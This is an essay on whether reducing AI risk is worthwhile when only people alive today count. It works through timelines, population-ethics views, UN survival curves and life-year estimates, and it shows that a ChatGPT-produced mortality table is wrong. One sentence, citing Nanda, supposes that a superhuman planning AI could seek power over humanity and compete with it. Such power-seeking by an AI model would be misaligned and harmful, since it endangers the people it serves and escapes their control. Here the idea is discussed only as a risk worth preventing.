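# How the case for AI risk based on people alive today depends on timelines and the chance of catastrophe

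## The case for AI risk that counts only people alive today

The near-termist case for reducing AI risk is that preventing an AI disaster should come before other causes even if we count only harms to people alive today. The better-known argument for the same priority starts from longtermism, the view that effects on the far future, including people not yet born, matter greatly for what to do now. When longtermists consider human extinction, they count both the deaths of the roughly 8 billion people alive today and the loss of all the generations who would never be born, while near-termists count only the deaths.

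Both arguments concern transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. "Arrival" means the arrival of transformative AI, and a timeline is a forecast of when that happens, with a probability for each year and not only a median. A catastrophe is an event in which AI kills all or most people alive at the time. In these terms the near-termist case has four premises:

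1. Transformative AI may arrive while people alive today are still alive.
2. If it arrives, it may kill them.
3. Money or work can lower the chance that it does.
4. The deaths averted per dollar exceed those from any rival use of the same money.

Disagreements about AI risk are often about when AI will arrive, even though people tend to argue about whether it would kill anyone. *Humanity isn't remotely longtermist* (2024), a post on the discussion site LessWrong, describes people who first say that AI wouldn't kill humans and later turn out to think that real AI won't come in their lifetimes. This is one writer's impression, not a survey, but it makes sense, because someone who counts only living people and expects AI to arrive in 2150 can accept every claim about its danger and still give their money to malaria nets.

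### Where the argument came from

In *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, Gregory Lewis (2018) considered the view that creating extra happy people has little or no value, and pointed out that extinction would still mean 7.6 billion premature deaths, the whole population at the time. Lewis knew of no earlier estimate of the value of reducing existential risk on this view and offered a rough one.

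In a 2021 podcast interview on the "common-sense case" for work on existential risk, Carl Shulman, a research associate at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, made the argument using government cost-benefit analysis. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of some other permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. US government agencies will pay up to about $4 million, depending on the agency, to prevent one expected death, a sum that economists call the value of a statistical life. At that price, the lives of all Americans are worth about $1,300 trillion. Suppose the chance of extinction over the next century is one in six, which is the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate for all causes, including AI. Then removing a hundredth of that risk is worth about $2.2 trillion to the United States, even without counting people in other countries or future generations. Shulman thought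 this reduction would cost far less. On this view, the case for making existential risk a priority rests on the factual claims that the risk is high and fairly cheap to reduce, and needs no special philosophy.

Two posts in early 2022 used this case to argue about how to introduce newcomers to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. In *Post 45*, Neel Nanda (2022) complained that the movement's introductory material spent too long on moral philosophy. Nanda worked on AI safety, had just joined the AI company Anthropic, and did not really identify as a longtermist. He argued that most of the movement's practical conclusions follow if AI has at least a 1% chance of causing human extinction within his lifetime, or if a pandemic has at least a 0.1% chance. His own estimate for AI was 10–20%. He reasoned that a system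 with superhuman abilities that could plan, and could understand what it would gain from power over people, could have an incentive to compete with humanity and might win.

Scott Alexander (2022) made much the same case as Nanda two months later, in *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"*. He used a forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who gave transformative AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052. If that forecast is right, the people at risk are "you and everyone you know" for a reader under about 50, and the argument doesn't need to appeal to descendants in the year 30,000. The journalist Matthew Yglesias made a similar argument in *What's long-term about "longtermism"?*.

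Alexander also did a calculation that raises most of the issues in the later debate. A one-in-a-million chance of preventing the apocalypse is worth about 7,000 lives. Charities of the sort that the evaluator GiveWell recommends could save that many for about $30 million. So $30 million of AI work has to cut the risk by more than one in a million to do more good than the charities. Alexander thought that it probably would, by a wide margin, and so doubted that the choice would ever come up in practice. The cost of saving lives through the charities is based on evidence, but the claim about what $30 million buys in AI safety is a hunch.

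In *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people*, Eli Lifland (2022) objected that Nanda had not estimated how much anyone can reduce the risk or compared AI work with other causes. Lifland's own rough estimates put AI work and the alternatives close enough that either could rank higher. Another forum writer, whom Lifland quotes, had seen no compelling estimate that an additional dollar for AI alignment competes with GiveWell's charities if future people don't count. Lewis had started on these calculations, but most people making the case in 2022 had not.

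William MacAskill, the philosopher whose definition of longtermism Alexander had targeted, replied that near-termists and longtermists may agree on what to do, but that the agreement is fragile. In one of his scenarios, AI progress slows for ten years and the near-term risk stops looking so high. People who had joined because AI might kill them would then have no reason to stay. Timelines have since shortened ("pretty dramatically" by 2024, according to *Humanity isn't remotely longtermist*), but the argument itself still depends on the near-term risk being high.

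### Some action, a good investment, or first place

People who say that AI risk matters even if we count only people alive today may mean that it deserves some action, that spending on it passes an ordinary cost-benefit test, or that it should come before every other cause. These claims need very different amounts of evidence.

*The Basic Argument for AI Safety* (2026), by the philosopher Richard Y. Chappell, is a clear example of an argument for some action. Chappell is answering people who think the subject isn't worth discussing at all. He starts from the claim that artificial superintelligence is a matter of time and that reasonable uncertainty allows at least a 1% chance of it within five years. He adds that nobody can be confident humanity would long survive it. He therefore considers a 1% chance of such a technology within a decade a credible near-term risk of extinction, and argues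 that such risks warrant urgent investigation and precaution. In a footnote, he leaves open what form the response should take.

This argument seems right, but it doesn't compare AI with other causes, so a reader could accept every step and still give most of the available money to global health. A commenter called fergusq, who thought even 1% was too high, added that AI safety work would be a poor choice even at 1%, because research on a technology that doesn't yet exist achieves little and plenty of people already work on it. Chappell answered the point about probability but said he didn't know enough about safety research to judge the other one. He hardly needs to, because his conclusion requires only that precaution can do some good. Ranking AI safety above other causes would require an estimate of how much good it does.

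A cost-benefit test does require a figure, but it sets a lenient threshold. Spending passes the test if the deaths it averts are worth more than the money spent, at the value a government normally puts on a life. That value is in the millions of dollars, so spending can pass while saving far fewer lives per dollar than the best charities, which save a life for a few thousand dollars. Shulman makes an argument of this kind in his interview, and he and Elliott Thornley later developed it as formal policy analysis in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*

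Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives careers advice, has estimated how much a programme that lowers existential risk by one percentage point could cost and still meet each of the two standards. It would pass a US government test if it cost less than $16.5 trillion. To save lives more cheaply than GiveWell's top charities, it would have to cost less than $234 billion. The second limit is about 70 times lower, even though the comparison with GiveWell's charities counts everyone in the world. A $1 trillion programme would therefore be excellent value for the US government but worse than malaria nets for a donor who wants to save as many lives as possible. So it is consistent to say that governments should spend much more on AI risk and that such a donor should give elsewhere.

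Of these claims, only the claim that AI risk comes first requires ranking it against other causes. *EA and AI safety schism*, a forum post, makes about the strongest version of that claim, that for a near-termist "nothing matters except AI". Supporting it requires estimates of how many deaths the next dollar would avert if spent on AI work and if spent on the best alternative. Yglesias, who thinks the risk is well worth reducing, also expected the return on a typical person's efforts to fall very fast as more people join in. Nanda wrote that it is reasonable to accept the argument and still think global poverty, factory farming or climate change is the bigger problem, though he disagreed. He therefore concedes that a 1% risk doesn't settle the ranking by itself.

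### The basic formula

To compare AI work with anything else, one needs an estimate of how many deaths it prevents. For a given sum of money and a given date of arrival:

**deaths averted = people still alive at arrival × chance of arrival × conditional risk × share of the risk removed**

*People still alive at arrival* means people alive today who will still be alive on the date of arrival, ignoring any effect of AI. The survival curve shows the share of them left after each number of years. Both exclude children born after today. A commenter on Lifland's post noticed that his estimates didn't account for survival. He multiplied a century's worth of risk by the whole present population, although nearly all of those people will die anyway in that time and be replaced by others. The survivors also get older, but an estimate in deaths gives an infant and a 90-year-old the same weight. Some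 people therefore prefer to count life-years at stake, the years of life that people alive today would lose if everyone died at a given date.

*Chance of arrival* is the probability that transformative AI arrives on or around that date. *Conditional risk* is the probability of catastrophe if it arrives. The two are easy to confuse because people quote so many small percentages. Chappell's 1% is a chance of arrival within a few years, so it has to be multiplied by the conditional risk to give a chance of death. If the conditional risk is 10%, that chance is 0.1%. Nanda's 1% is a chance of extinction, which already includes the conditional risk.

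*Share of the risk removed*, usually called tractability, is the fraction of the remaining risk that the money removes. "Reducing the risk by 1%" can mean going from 10% to 9.9%, or from 10% to 9%, which is ten times as good. Lifland had to guess which of the two a published estimate meant. In the formula, the share is always a fraction of the risk, so 1% means going from 10% to 9.9%.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that someone spends $1 billion on AI safety. Transformative AI has a 50% chance of arriving in 20 years and otherwise never arrives. Of the people alive today, 7 billion will still be living then. If the AI arrives, there is a 10% risk that everyone dies, and the money removes a thousandth of that risk. The expected number of deaths averted is 7 billion × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.001, or 350,000, at a cost of about $2,900 each. GiveWell's 2022 figure, which Lifland used for comparison,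 was $4,500 per life saved, so in this example AI safety work saves lives more cheaply.

If the date is instead 60 years from today and nothing else changes, perhaps 3 billion of today's people will still be alive. The money then averts 150,000 deaths at about $6,700 each, and malaria nets do more good per dollar. The ranking switches at the date when about 4.4 billion of today's people are still alive. That date is a threshold, meaning a date or probability at which AI work and the comparator do equal good per dollar.

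A real timeline spreads the chance of arrival over many years, so one does the multiplication for each year and adds up the results. A later timeline lowers the total because more of the probability falls in years when few of today's people are still alive, or after they have all died, when it adds nothing.

The formula assumes that the timeline doesn't affect the conditional risk or the share removed, but in reality it might affect both. A later arrival gives researchers longer to make AI safe, which might lower the conditional risk. It might also change what a dollar achieves today. Nanda thought that risk from some future and still unknown kind of AI would be much harder to reduce by working on it now. One commenter on his post expected the world to spend $100 billion on existential risk over the next century regardless of what any one donor did, with the later billions achieving far less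 than the early ones. Anyone who wants to include such effects has to use a different conditional risk or a different share removed for each arrival date.

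## Deciding whose deaths count

How much a later arrival weakens the near-termist case depends on who counts as a victim. Take a catastrophe that kills everyone alive in 2066, forty years from now. There are three ways to count its victims:

- people alive both today and in 2066
- everyone alive in 2066, including people born after today
- everyone alive in 2066, plus everyone who would have been born later if humanity had survived

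About 8.3 billion people are alive in 2026, according to the news agency Inter Press Service. The United Nations expects the population to peak at around 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, so 10 billion is a fair guess for 2066. The statistics site GeoRank projects a median age of 37 for 2050, and the median is rising, so it should be close to 40 by 2066. A baby born this year will be 40 then, so roughly half of the people alive in 2066 are alive already. The catastrophe therefore kills about 10 billion people, about 5 billion of whom are alive today.

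Estimates of how many people would have been born later are only orders of magnitude. The philosopher Hayden Wilkinson suggests in *How to neglect the long term* that our descendants may outnumber us by more than 100,000 to one, which would be some 800 trillion people.

The differences grow if the catastrophe comes in 2150 instead:

| Who counts | Catastrophe in 2066 | Catastrophe in 2150 |
|---|---|---|
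| People alive both today and then | about 5 billion | almost nobody |
| Everyone alive then | about 10 billion | perhaps 10 billion |
| Everyone alive then and everyone who would have been born later | 800 trillion or more | nearly as many |

The later an AI catastrophe happens, the fewer of the people alive today it could kill, because more of them will already have died of other causes. This is a reason to put off work on AI only for someone who counts just those people. Someone who counts everyone alive in 2150 may still have other reasons to wait, for example that researchers will know more later.

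The choice of whose lives count can also outweigh everything else in the calculation. Thornley, in *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views*, imagines a donor choosing between two charities for a gift of $4,500. A malaria charity would use the money to save one child, who would live another 70 years. A charity that works on nuclear risk would use it to raise humanity's chance of surviving the century by one in ten quadrillion. If survival means 100 quadrillion future lives and all of them count, the gift to the nuclear charity saves ten lives in expectation. If only the 8 billion people alive today count, it saves less than a millionth of a life.

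### The views behind the counts

Population ethics is the branch of philosophy that deals with choices about how many people will exist and who they will be. Total utilitarianism values a population by adding up the welfare of everyone in it, so it supports counting the people who would have been born later. Person-affecting views support the smaller counts. Under these views, as Thornley defines them, how much a person's welfare matters depends on when that person exists, or on whether they would exist whatever we did. The philosopher Jan Narveson's slogan is that we are "in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people".

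Under presentism, the simplest person-affecting view, only people who exist now count, and everyone else is "extra", in Thornley's term. *Common-sense cases where "hypothetical future people" matter*, a forum post that argues against presentists, says they hold that an act can be good or bad only if it is good or bad for someone who exists at the time of the act. Presentism gives the count of 5 billion in 2066.

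Necessitarianism counts only the people who will exist whatever we choose. *How important is population ethics* (2014), a post on an Oxford ethics blog, gives the example of Linda, the happy child Lucia and Leo would have had if they had met. They never meet, so Linda is a merely possible person, and a necessitarian sees no loss in her absence.

Presentists and necessitarians disagree about people who are certain to exist but don't exist yet. Lewis gives the example of a bomb with a timer set for 1,000 years. A presentist doesn't count its victims, but a necessitarian does, as long as planting the bomb doesn't affect who they are. Lewis points out that a view restricted to people who exist now has a short time horizon. On such a view, spending the same money to remove the same amount of risk does less good in ten years than it does today, because some people alive now will have died and those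 born since will hardly count.

Other views hold that killing someone who has been born is a harm but failing to create someone is not. Thornley describes a family of these views that tells us to minimise harm, where harm is the amount by which a person's life falls short of how well it could have gone. A person can't be harmed in an outcome in which they never exist. So a woman who dies at 20 in 2066 is harmed by losing the sixty years she might have had, but her death doesn't harm the grandchildren who are never born as a result. The philosopher Melinda Roberts defends a similar view in *Modal Ethics* (2018). She argues that we don't have to bring an extra group of people into existence, but if we do, we mustn't leave them worse off when we could make them better off without unduly burdening anyone else.

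These views seem to give the count of 10 billion, and they are enough to imply that extinction would be very bad. In *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, Pummer denies that anyone must create people just because they would be happy, but accepts that there is moral pressure to avoid extinction. So someone can reject longtermism's largest numbers without being a presentist.

Few philosophers are clearly presentists. In Thornley's survey, Frances Kamm's view "seems largely presentist", and several other philosophers seem presentist in some passages but not in others. Peter Singer and Ben Bradley discuss a version of necessitarianism without endorsing it.

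### How AI policy changes who is born

Necessitarianism counts only people who will exist whatever we choose. Our choices affect which children are born next year, so the view can exclude them. This is a problem for near-termists who hope to use it to count these children but not endless future generations.

Derek Parfit, in *Energy Policy and the Further Future* (1983), explains the difficulty with two cases. In the first, a lazy technician doesn't check a tank of nuclear waste, and two centuries later it leaks, killing and injuring thousands of people. The same people would have been born either way, so the technician has made things worse for them. In the second, a community chooses an energy policy that raises living standards for two centuries and then causes a similar catastrophe. But this policy changes whom people marry and when they conceive, and a child conceived a month earlier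 or later comes from different cells and is a different child. Parfit reckons that the timing of thousands of conceptions changed in 1974 just because a miners' strike made British television close down an hour early. The policy's effects build up over generations, and after two centuries nobody is alive who would have been born under the other policy.

The victims of the risky policy would therefore never have existed without it. If their lives were worth living despite the catastrophe, the policy wasn't worse for them than the alternative. Most people still think the policy is wrong, but it is hard to say whom it wrongs. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem.

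A decision about AI is much more like the energy policy than the unchecked tank. A law that delays powerful AI by ten years changes what jobs people have, where they live and whom they meet. Suppose a girl is born in 2046 under a lax AI policy and dies with everyone else in 2066. Under a strict policy, her parents would have conceived at another time or never met, so the strict policy would not have given her sixty more years of life. Because she exists only if the policy is lax, a strict necessitarian does not count her death.

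Whose deaths count depends a good deal on how quickly a policy changes who is born. Parfit allowed two centuries for the replacement to be complete. If it took that long, most people born over the next few decades would exist under either policy and would count. One commenter on Lewis's post assumes instead that small effects change the identity of everyone not yet conceived. This faster replacement seems closer to the truth for large policies, since an hour of television is enough to change which child a couple has. It is less clear for a single donation to a research group, which might affect few people outside the field for years.

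If the replacement is fast, nearly all of the necessary people in 2066 are already alive today. The necessitarian's count falls from 10 billion towards 5 billion, and by 2150 it is close to zero. So strict necessitarianism becomes more like presentism over a few decades, even though it is based on rejecting the idea that it matters when someone is born.

The views about killing have the same problem if they compare each victim only with the same person under the other policy. The girl born in 2046 would not exist under the strict policy, so the lax policy doesn't shorten her life. Counting her death requires one of the several proposed responses to the non-identity problem.

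One option is to compare people by role. Thornley calls a view "wide" if it matches people across two outcomes even when they are different individuals. Suppose we can create either a healthy person or a different, unhealthy one. A "narrow" view permits either choice, but a wide view treats the two as counterparts and requires us to create the healthy one. Applied to AI, a wide view matches the girl who dies at 20 with a child who would have lived to 80 under the strict policy, and counts the sixty years as a loss. The generations after 2066 have no counterparts in the outcome where everyone dies, so they remain extra people. The result is very close to counting everyone alive at the time. However, as Thornley notes, a wide view is hard to reconcile with the idea that makes person-affecting views attractive, which is that one outcome can't be better than another unless it is better for somebody.

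Another way is to appeal to rights. Floris (2026), in *Intergenerational moral inequality and the long-term future*, argues that even distant future people already have moral status, as "expected persons", and with it at least some rights. If one of these rights is a right not to be killed, a policy that leads to the girl's death can violate that right without making her worse off than she would otherwise have been.

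Parfit denies that a wrong needs a victim. He tests this with two medical programmes. One treats pregnant women for a condition that would give their child a handicap. The other warns women with a temporary condition to wait two months before conceiving, so that they have a different child, without the handicap. Each programme leads to 1,000 healthy births a year in place of 1,000 births with the handicap, but there is money for only one. Cancelling the first would be worse for particular children, while cancelling the second would be worse for nobody, since the children then born with the handicap would never have existed if the programme had gone ahead. Parfit judges the programmes equally worthwhile, and so thinks the objection to the risky energy policy may be just as strong as the objection to the technician's laziness.

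This seems the right verdict on the medical programmes, and it is enough reason to count the girl born in 2046 after all. It doesn't settle whether the generations after 2066 matter too, because both programmes lead to the same number of births. A near-termist can agree with Parfit that it makes no difference *which* people live in 2066 and still think nothing is lost if nobody is alive in 2166.

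Thornley would reject all person-affecting views. On these views, whether someone counts as extra can depend on whether they are the same person as someone in another outcome or at another time. He has some sympathy for the argument that such questions have no answer. If the argument is right, there is no principled basis for counting only people alive today, and the timeline problem disappears.

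### Is it arbitrary to ignore a child born next year?

Presentism avoids the non-identity problem because nothing we do next can change who is alive now. But it has the awkward result that a child born next year who dies in a catastrophe at 20 counts for nothing today, while her brother, born last year, counts in full.

Parfit says that someone who leaves a man-trap on their land is to blame if, ten years later, it maims a five-year-old. Hardly anyone would accept the excuse that the child didn't exist when the trap was set. The forum discussion *Should we discount future people* gives a larger example, in which a billion people are certain to be born in a barren desert next year. A presentist would have no reason to start moving food there until they were born.

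A presentist can answer that they will care about these people once they arrive. This works when help can wait, but the food takes time to move, and AI safety research may take decades. Presentists can also predict that they will change their minds. If a catastrophe is coming in 2150, a presentist today has almost nobody to protect, but one in 2140 will have nearly 10 billion people to protect and ten years to do it. Everyone may do worse as a result. A commenter on Lewis's post argues that every generation is better off if each looks ahead for later ones than if each considers only the people who matter to it at the time.

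LessWrong readers discussed the same question in the comments on Nate Soares's *A case for courage when speaking of AI danger* (2025). One commenter had assumed that people who count only the 8 billion people alive today would also care about anyone born in the next 20 years or so. On reflection, the commenter decided that this already amounts to caring about future people, because those born by then are not really different from future people in general.

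Another commenter disagreed, because they had different intuitions about preventing someone's birth and waiting until someone is born to kill them. If someone did something today that would reliably end the human race in 2035, people might measure the loss in any of the three ways listed above. The commenter guessed that counting only people alive both today and in 2035 would be the rarest. The other two ways both involve caring about future people in some sense, but the commenter thought it important to distinguish them, and suggested calling the people who will be alive at the time of the catastrophe "future-present" and the people who would have come after them "future-future".

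The first commenter is right that anyone who counts future-present people has given up presentism. But the second has the stronger argument, because one can care about future-present people without accepting longtermism. In the 2066 example, adding future-present people doubles the number of victims, and adding future-future people then multiplies that total by 80,000.

In a footnote to his post on existential risk, Lifland raised a different worry. If future people don't matter, he asked, why should distant strangers matter as much as the people close to us? He thought caring only about present people was "incompletely relative", a phrase from Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984).

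Parfit was attacking the self-interest theory, on which the rational thing for each person to do is whatever makes their own life go best. This theory lets me favour myself over other people but not the present over my own future. Parfit compares it with two purer theories. Impartial benevolence allows neither kind of favouritism, while the present-aim theory, on which I have most reason to do what would best achieve my present aims, allows both. The self-interest theory is a hybrid, and Parfit asks why, if the agent gets special treatment, the time of acting shouldn't get it too.

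A presentist who gives to malaria charities gives a stranger in Malawi the same weight as a neighbour, but doesn't give children born next year the same weight as those born this year. Such a person would seem more consistent if they either cared about future people too or cared mainly about themselves and their family. Lifland doubted that people who cared only about their own circle would work on AI at all, since they would probably do better to enjoy the time they have.

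The best reply comes from the philosopher Robert Adams (1989), in *Should Ethics Be More Impersonal?*, a review of Parfit's book. Adams thought the self-interest theory was false, but he didn't see why people who find it plausible should need a special argument for giving weight to one relation and not to another. Parfit gives no argument for his own view that pain matters to what it is rational to do and the smell of eucalyptus doesn't. He would say this is obvious, but that is an appeal to intuition, and his opponents can appeal to intuition too.

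Others have offered reasons for favouring people close to us in time. Lloyd (2021), in *Time discounting, consistency and special obligations*, imagines someone who can stop either a missile that will kill 5,000 people in five days or one that will kill 6,000 in 70 years, but not both. Many of the people Lloyd asked would stop the first. He compares nearness in time to the ties that give us special duties to family and compatriots. Stefan Riedener argues that caring as much about far-future people as about our contemporaries would make our lives less authentic and less meaningful, although he thinks we should probably do much more for the far future than we do.

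These replies answer Lifland's charge that a hybrid must be confused, but they do little to support presentism. Lloyd measures the time from the choice to the harm, not to anyone's birth, so on his view a child born next year who dies the year after counts for more than an adult alive today who dies in 2066. Adams's reply makes the dispute depend on intuitions about cases, and presentism conflicts with common intuitions about the man-trap and the desert. The distinction between killing people and not creating them is easier to defend. It doesn't favour the present, so Lifland's objection doesn't apply to it, and many people find it plausible on reflection.

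### Who has a timeline problem

The timeline problem applies fully to presentists, who may even want some kinds of AI sooner, hoping it would save people who will otherwise die of old age. Strict necessitarians are in nearly the same position on large questions of policy. So is anyone who thinks killing is a harm but compares how each victim fares only with how that same person would fare under the other policy.

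People who count everyone alive when a catastrophe happens, including those not yet born today, get a total of around 10 billion deaths whatever the date. The date may still change what they should do first.

In its strict form, the near-termist case has the same problem as presentism. But many of the people who make the case probably aren't presentists. Nanda and Alexander wanted an argument that would persuade newcomers, and they could want that without thinking that a child born in 2030 doesn't matter. If timelines lengthened by a century, people like this might still care about the risk, but their case would then depend on a modest concern for future people, and they could no longer say it needs none.

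The death toll someone assigns to a catastrophe also depends on how sure they are of their view. Lewis thinks that most people should be uncertain about population ethics, though he says that how to act on such uncertainty is disputed. One simple method is to average the counts, weighted by the probability of each view. Someone who gives an 80% chance to presentism and 20% to counting everyone alive at the time would put the toll at 6 billion for a catastrophe in 2066 and 2 billion for one in 2150. A convinced presentist would put the 2150 toll at almost nothing.

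## Working out how much living people would lose at each date

A presentist estimating how much today's people would lose in a catastrophe in 2056 needs to know how many of them will still be alive then and how much longer they would otherwise live. The United Nations' population projections are good enough to estimate both.

### How many people will still be alive

The survival curve is easier to work out for the world than for a single country, because migration changes a country's population but not the world's. To estimate how many people alive in 2026 will still be alive in a future year, one can take the projected world population for that year and subtract everyone born after 2026. For 2056, that leaves the people aged 30 or over.

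The calculation is simplest for 2050. Visic's *Population Projections by Country to 2100* gives a world population of 9.66 billion for that year, and Liu's *How many children under 5 worldwide?* (2024) gives 3.25 billion people under 25. The other 6.41 billion were already alive in 2025, when the world had about 8.23 billion people, so about 78% of the people alive in 2025 should still be alive in 2050. Both sets of figures come from the latest edition of the United Nations' population projections, *World Population Prospects 2024*, and the next edition should appear in July 2027.

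For other dates, one can take the 2026 population in five-year age groups from Visic's *Population Pyramids for the World and 195 Countries* and age each group forward five years at a time. The estimates below assume that the death rate at each age falls by about 1% a year until the mid-2050s and more slowly after that. This assumption roughly fits the projection in the United Nations' *WPP2024 Key Messages* (2024) that life expectancy at birth will rise from 73.3 years in 2024 to 77.4 in 2054.

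| Years from now | Date | People alive today who are still alive | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2036 | 7.7 billion | 92% |
| 20 | 2046 | 6.9 billion | 83% |
| 30 | 2056 | 6.0 billion | 73% |
| 40 | 2066 | 5.1 billion | 61% |
| 50 | 2076 | 4.0 billion | 49% |
| 75 | 2101 | 1.4 billion | 17% |
| 100 | 2126 | under 0.1 billion | under 1% |

These figures are estimates, but the method gives 78% after 25 years, the same as the direct subtraction. The last row is the least certain because it depends on how many of today's small children reach 100, and the UN's projections stop at 2100.

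The survival curve is much less uncertain than most projections for this century. The UN's low-fertility and high-fertility scenarios for 2100 differ by more than 7 billion people, but the difference is entirely people not yet born, whom a presentist doesn't count. For 2050, the UN puts the world population between 9.42 and 9.90 billion with 95% probability. Even if all of that uncertainty were about how long people alive today will live, the share surviving 25 years would be between 75% and 81%. The curve leaves out a larger uncertainty, which is whether AI will extend people's lives.

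The curve starts off shallow because the world's population is young, with half of the people alive today under 31.1. On the same assumptions, a child under five has about a 97% chance of living to 2056. The chance is about 89% for someone in their early thirties, 67% for someone in their late forties and 22% for someone in their early sixties. People are also dying at later ages. The United Nations projects that by the late 2050s more than half of all deaths will be at 80 or over, compared with 17% in 1995.

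The curve gets steep only when today's large generations of children and young adults grow old. It falls 8 percentage points in the first ten years and 12 or 13 between 2066 and 2076.

### How many years they would lose

A catastrophe in 2076 would still kill about half of the people alive today, but most of them would be old by then. The UN expects 2.2 billion people to be 65 or over by the late 2070s. All of them have already been born, and they would make up more than half of the people alive in 2026 who were still living. Someone who thinks losing sixty years of life is worse than losing five will therefore want to count the life-years at stake.

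These can be read off the survival curve. A person's remaining years at some date are just the later years in which they would have been alive. To add them up over everyone, one can count the survivors in each later year and sum the counts. If *S(u)* is the number of today's people alive *u* years from now, the life-years at stake at date *t* are the area under the curve beyond *t*:

**L(t) = ∫ S(u) du, from u = t onwards**

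If a catastrophe killed everyone in 2056, people alive today would lose about 6.0 billion life-years in the first year, a little less in the next, and so on until the last of them would have died anyway. The total is around 180 billion life-years. If everyone died today, the total would be about 400 billion, or 48 years each.

| Date of catastrophe | Life-years at stake | Share of today's total | Average years lost per victim |
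|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 400 billion | 100% | 48 |
| 2036 | 320 billion | 80% | 42 |
| 2046 | 250 billion | 62% | 36 |
| 2056 | 180 billion | 46% | 30 |
| 2066 | 130 billion | 32% | 25 |
| 2076 | 80 billion | 21% | 20 |
| 2101 | 14 billion | 4% | 10 |
| 2126 | almost none | about 0% | a few |

Life-years fall faster than the head count because both the number of survivors and the time each has left shrink. At present, about 62 million of the 8.3 billion people alive today die each year, which lowers the head count by about 0.75%. Nearly all of the 8.3 billion also use up one of their remaining years, which lowers the life-years at stake by about 2%.

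People alive today would lose fewer life-years in a later catastrophe only because they will already have lived the difference. If the catastrophe comes in 2056 rather than tomorrow, they will live about 220 billion years in total before it. This is good for them, but it weakens the case for spending money now to prevent the later catastrophe.

### When the case has halved

If the conditional risk and the share of it that money can remove are the same whatever the arrival date, the near-termist case is proportional to one of these two curves, depending on whether we count lives or life-years. Counted in lives, the case is half as strong if arrival is 49 years away, in about 2075, as it would be if arrival were today. Counted in life-years, it halves if arrival is 27 years away, in about 2053, and falls to a quarter if arrival is in roughly 2072.

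If the benefits of AI work are counted in life-years, the benefits of the rival cause must be too. Malaria charities mostly save young children, and in Thornley's example of the two charities, the child saved lives another 70 years. The average victim of an AI catastrophe would lose 48 years if it happened today and 30 if it happened in 2056. Counting life-years instead of lives therefore makes AI work look worse compared with malaria nets, even if the catastrophe happened today.

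In the invented example used earlier to explain the basic formula, counting life-years instead of lives brings the threshold 35 years closer, with everything else unchanged. Malaria nets, at $4,500 per life, did more good than AI work once fewer than about 4.4 billion of today's people were left, which the survival curve puts at around 2072. If each child saved gains 70 years, the nets cost about $64 per life-year. To match them, AI work needs a little over 310 billion life-years at stake, which is the case only until about 2037.

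Neither unit is obviously right. Counting lives treats a death at 95 as being as bad as a death at 5, which few people believe when they have to choose. Counting life-years treats one young adult's death as being as bad as the deaths of several people in their eighties, which many people also find objectionable. But the choice has to be explicit, because someone who quotes "8 billion deaths" for AI and "a child's whole life" for malaria nets is counting lives for one and life-years for the other.

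Uncertainty about the arrival date makes little difference as long as the average date is within the next half-century. If AI is equally likely to arrive in 2036 or 2076, an average of 70% of people alive today would still be alive when it arrives, compared with 73% if it were certain to arrive in 2056. The share of their life-years remaining would average 50% under the split timeline and 46% under the certain date. Probability that falls after about 2100 does make a difference, because by then people alive today would have very little left to lose on either measure.

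### A table with the deaths too early

Some people who discuss this question use figures that are badly wrong. One commenter on LessWrong wanted to show how many people would die of old age while waiting for AI that might extend their lives, and posted a table that ChatGPT had produced. It begins in 2025 with a population of 8.23 billion:

| Years from now | Share dead, according to ChatGPT | Share dead, from the UN data |
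|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8% | 8% |
| 20 | 25% | 17% |
| 30 | 49% | 27% |
| 40 | 74% | 39% |
| 50 | 86% | 51% |

The table's first row is right, but later rows are increasingly far from the projections. For 2055, it has 4.0 billion people dead and 4.2 billion alive, which is inconsistent with the UN's figures. The 3.25 billion people under 25 in 2050 will be under 30 in 2055, and about 650 million more children will have been born by then, which makes about 3.9 billion people under 30. Adding ChatGPT's 4.2 billion survivors gives a world population of 8.1 billion, but Visic reports a UN projection of 9.85 billion. With the UN's total, just under 6 billion of the people alive in 2025 are still living and about 2.3 billion have died, so ChatGPT's number of deaths is about 75% too high.

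A quicker check also shows that the table is wrong. The median age is 31 and life expectancy at birth is 73, so a person of median age can expect to live at least 42 more years. They will probably live longer than that, because they have already survived childhood and medicine will improve. It would take a disaster for half of today's people to die within 30 years. By the UN data, half will have died after about 49 years, nearly two decades later than in the table.

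This error understates what is at stake in the near-termist case. The table has only 26% of today's people still alive after 40 years, but the true figure is about 61%. Someone counting lives who relied on the table would value preventing a catastrophe in the 2060s at less than half of what they should. For the later dates, the table happens to be closer to the life-year curve, since it shows 51% of people remaining after 30 years, when 46% of life-years actually remain. The correct figures also weaken the commenter's point about waiting. Many people would still die before AI arrived in 2055, but a bit over a quarter of today's population rather than half.

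### Thornley's 80% figure

Shulman and Thornley faced a similar problem when they argued that the US government should spend more to prevent catastrophes. They propose measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters that would cost less than $400 billion over ten years. On cautious assumptions, they value the American lives saved at $646 billion or more. But a catastrophe in 2035 would also kill American children born after 2025, so part of this benefit doesn't go to people alive today.

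To remove that part, Thornley calculated that about 80% of the American life-years saved by averting a catastrophe in 2035 would go to people alive in 2025. Taking 80% of $646 billion gives $517 billion, so the measures are still worth their cost if only living Americans count.

The curve for the world's life-years at stake also stands at 80% after ten years, because people alive today have 400 billion years left now and will still have 320 billion in 2036. Thornley's ratio measures something different, the share of the loss to everyone alive in 2035 that would fall on people born by 2025. The other 20% would fall on children under ten. They will be only about a tenth of Americans in 2035, but their share of the loss is larger because they will have nearly their whole lives ahead of them.

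One can estimate the same ratio for the world. Liu gives a figure of about 1.3 billion children under ten in both 2030 and 2050, so there should be about that many in 2036. If each has some 74 years left, they would lose 95 billion life-years in a catastrophe that year. People alive today would lose 320 billion, or about 77% of the total. By 2056, everyone under 30 will have been born after today, and the share of the loss falling on people alive today would be down to around 40%, even though 73% of today's people would still be alive.

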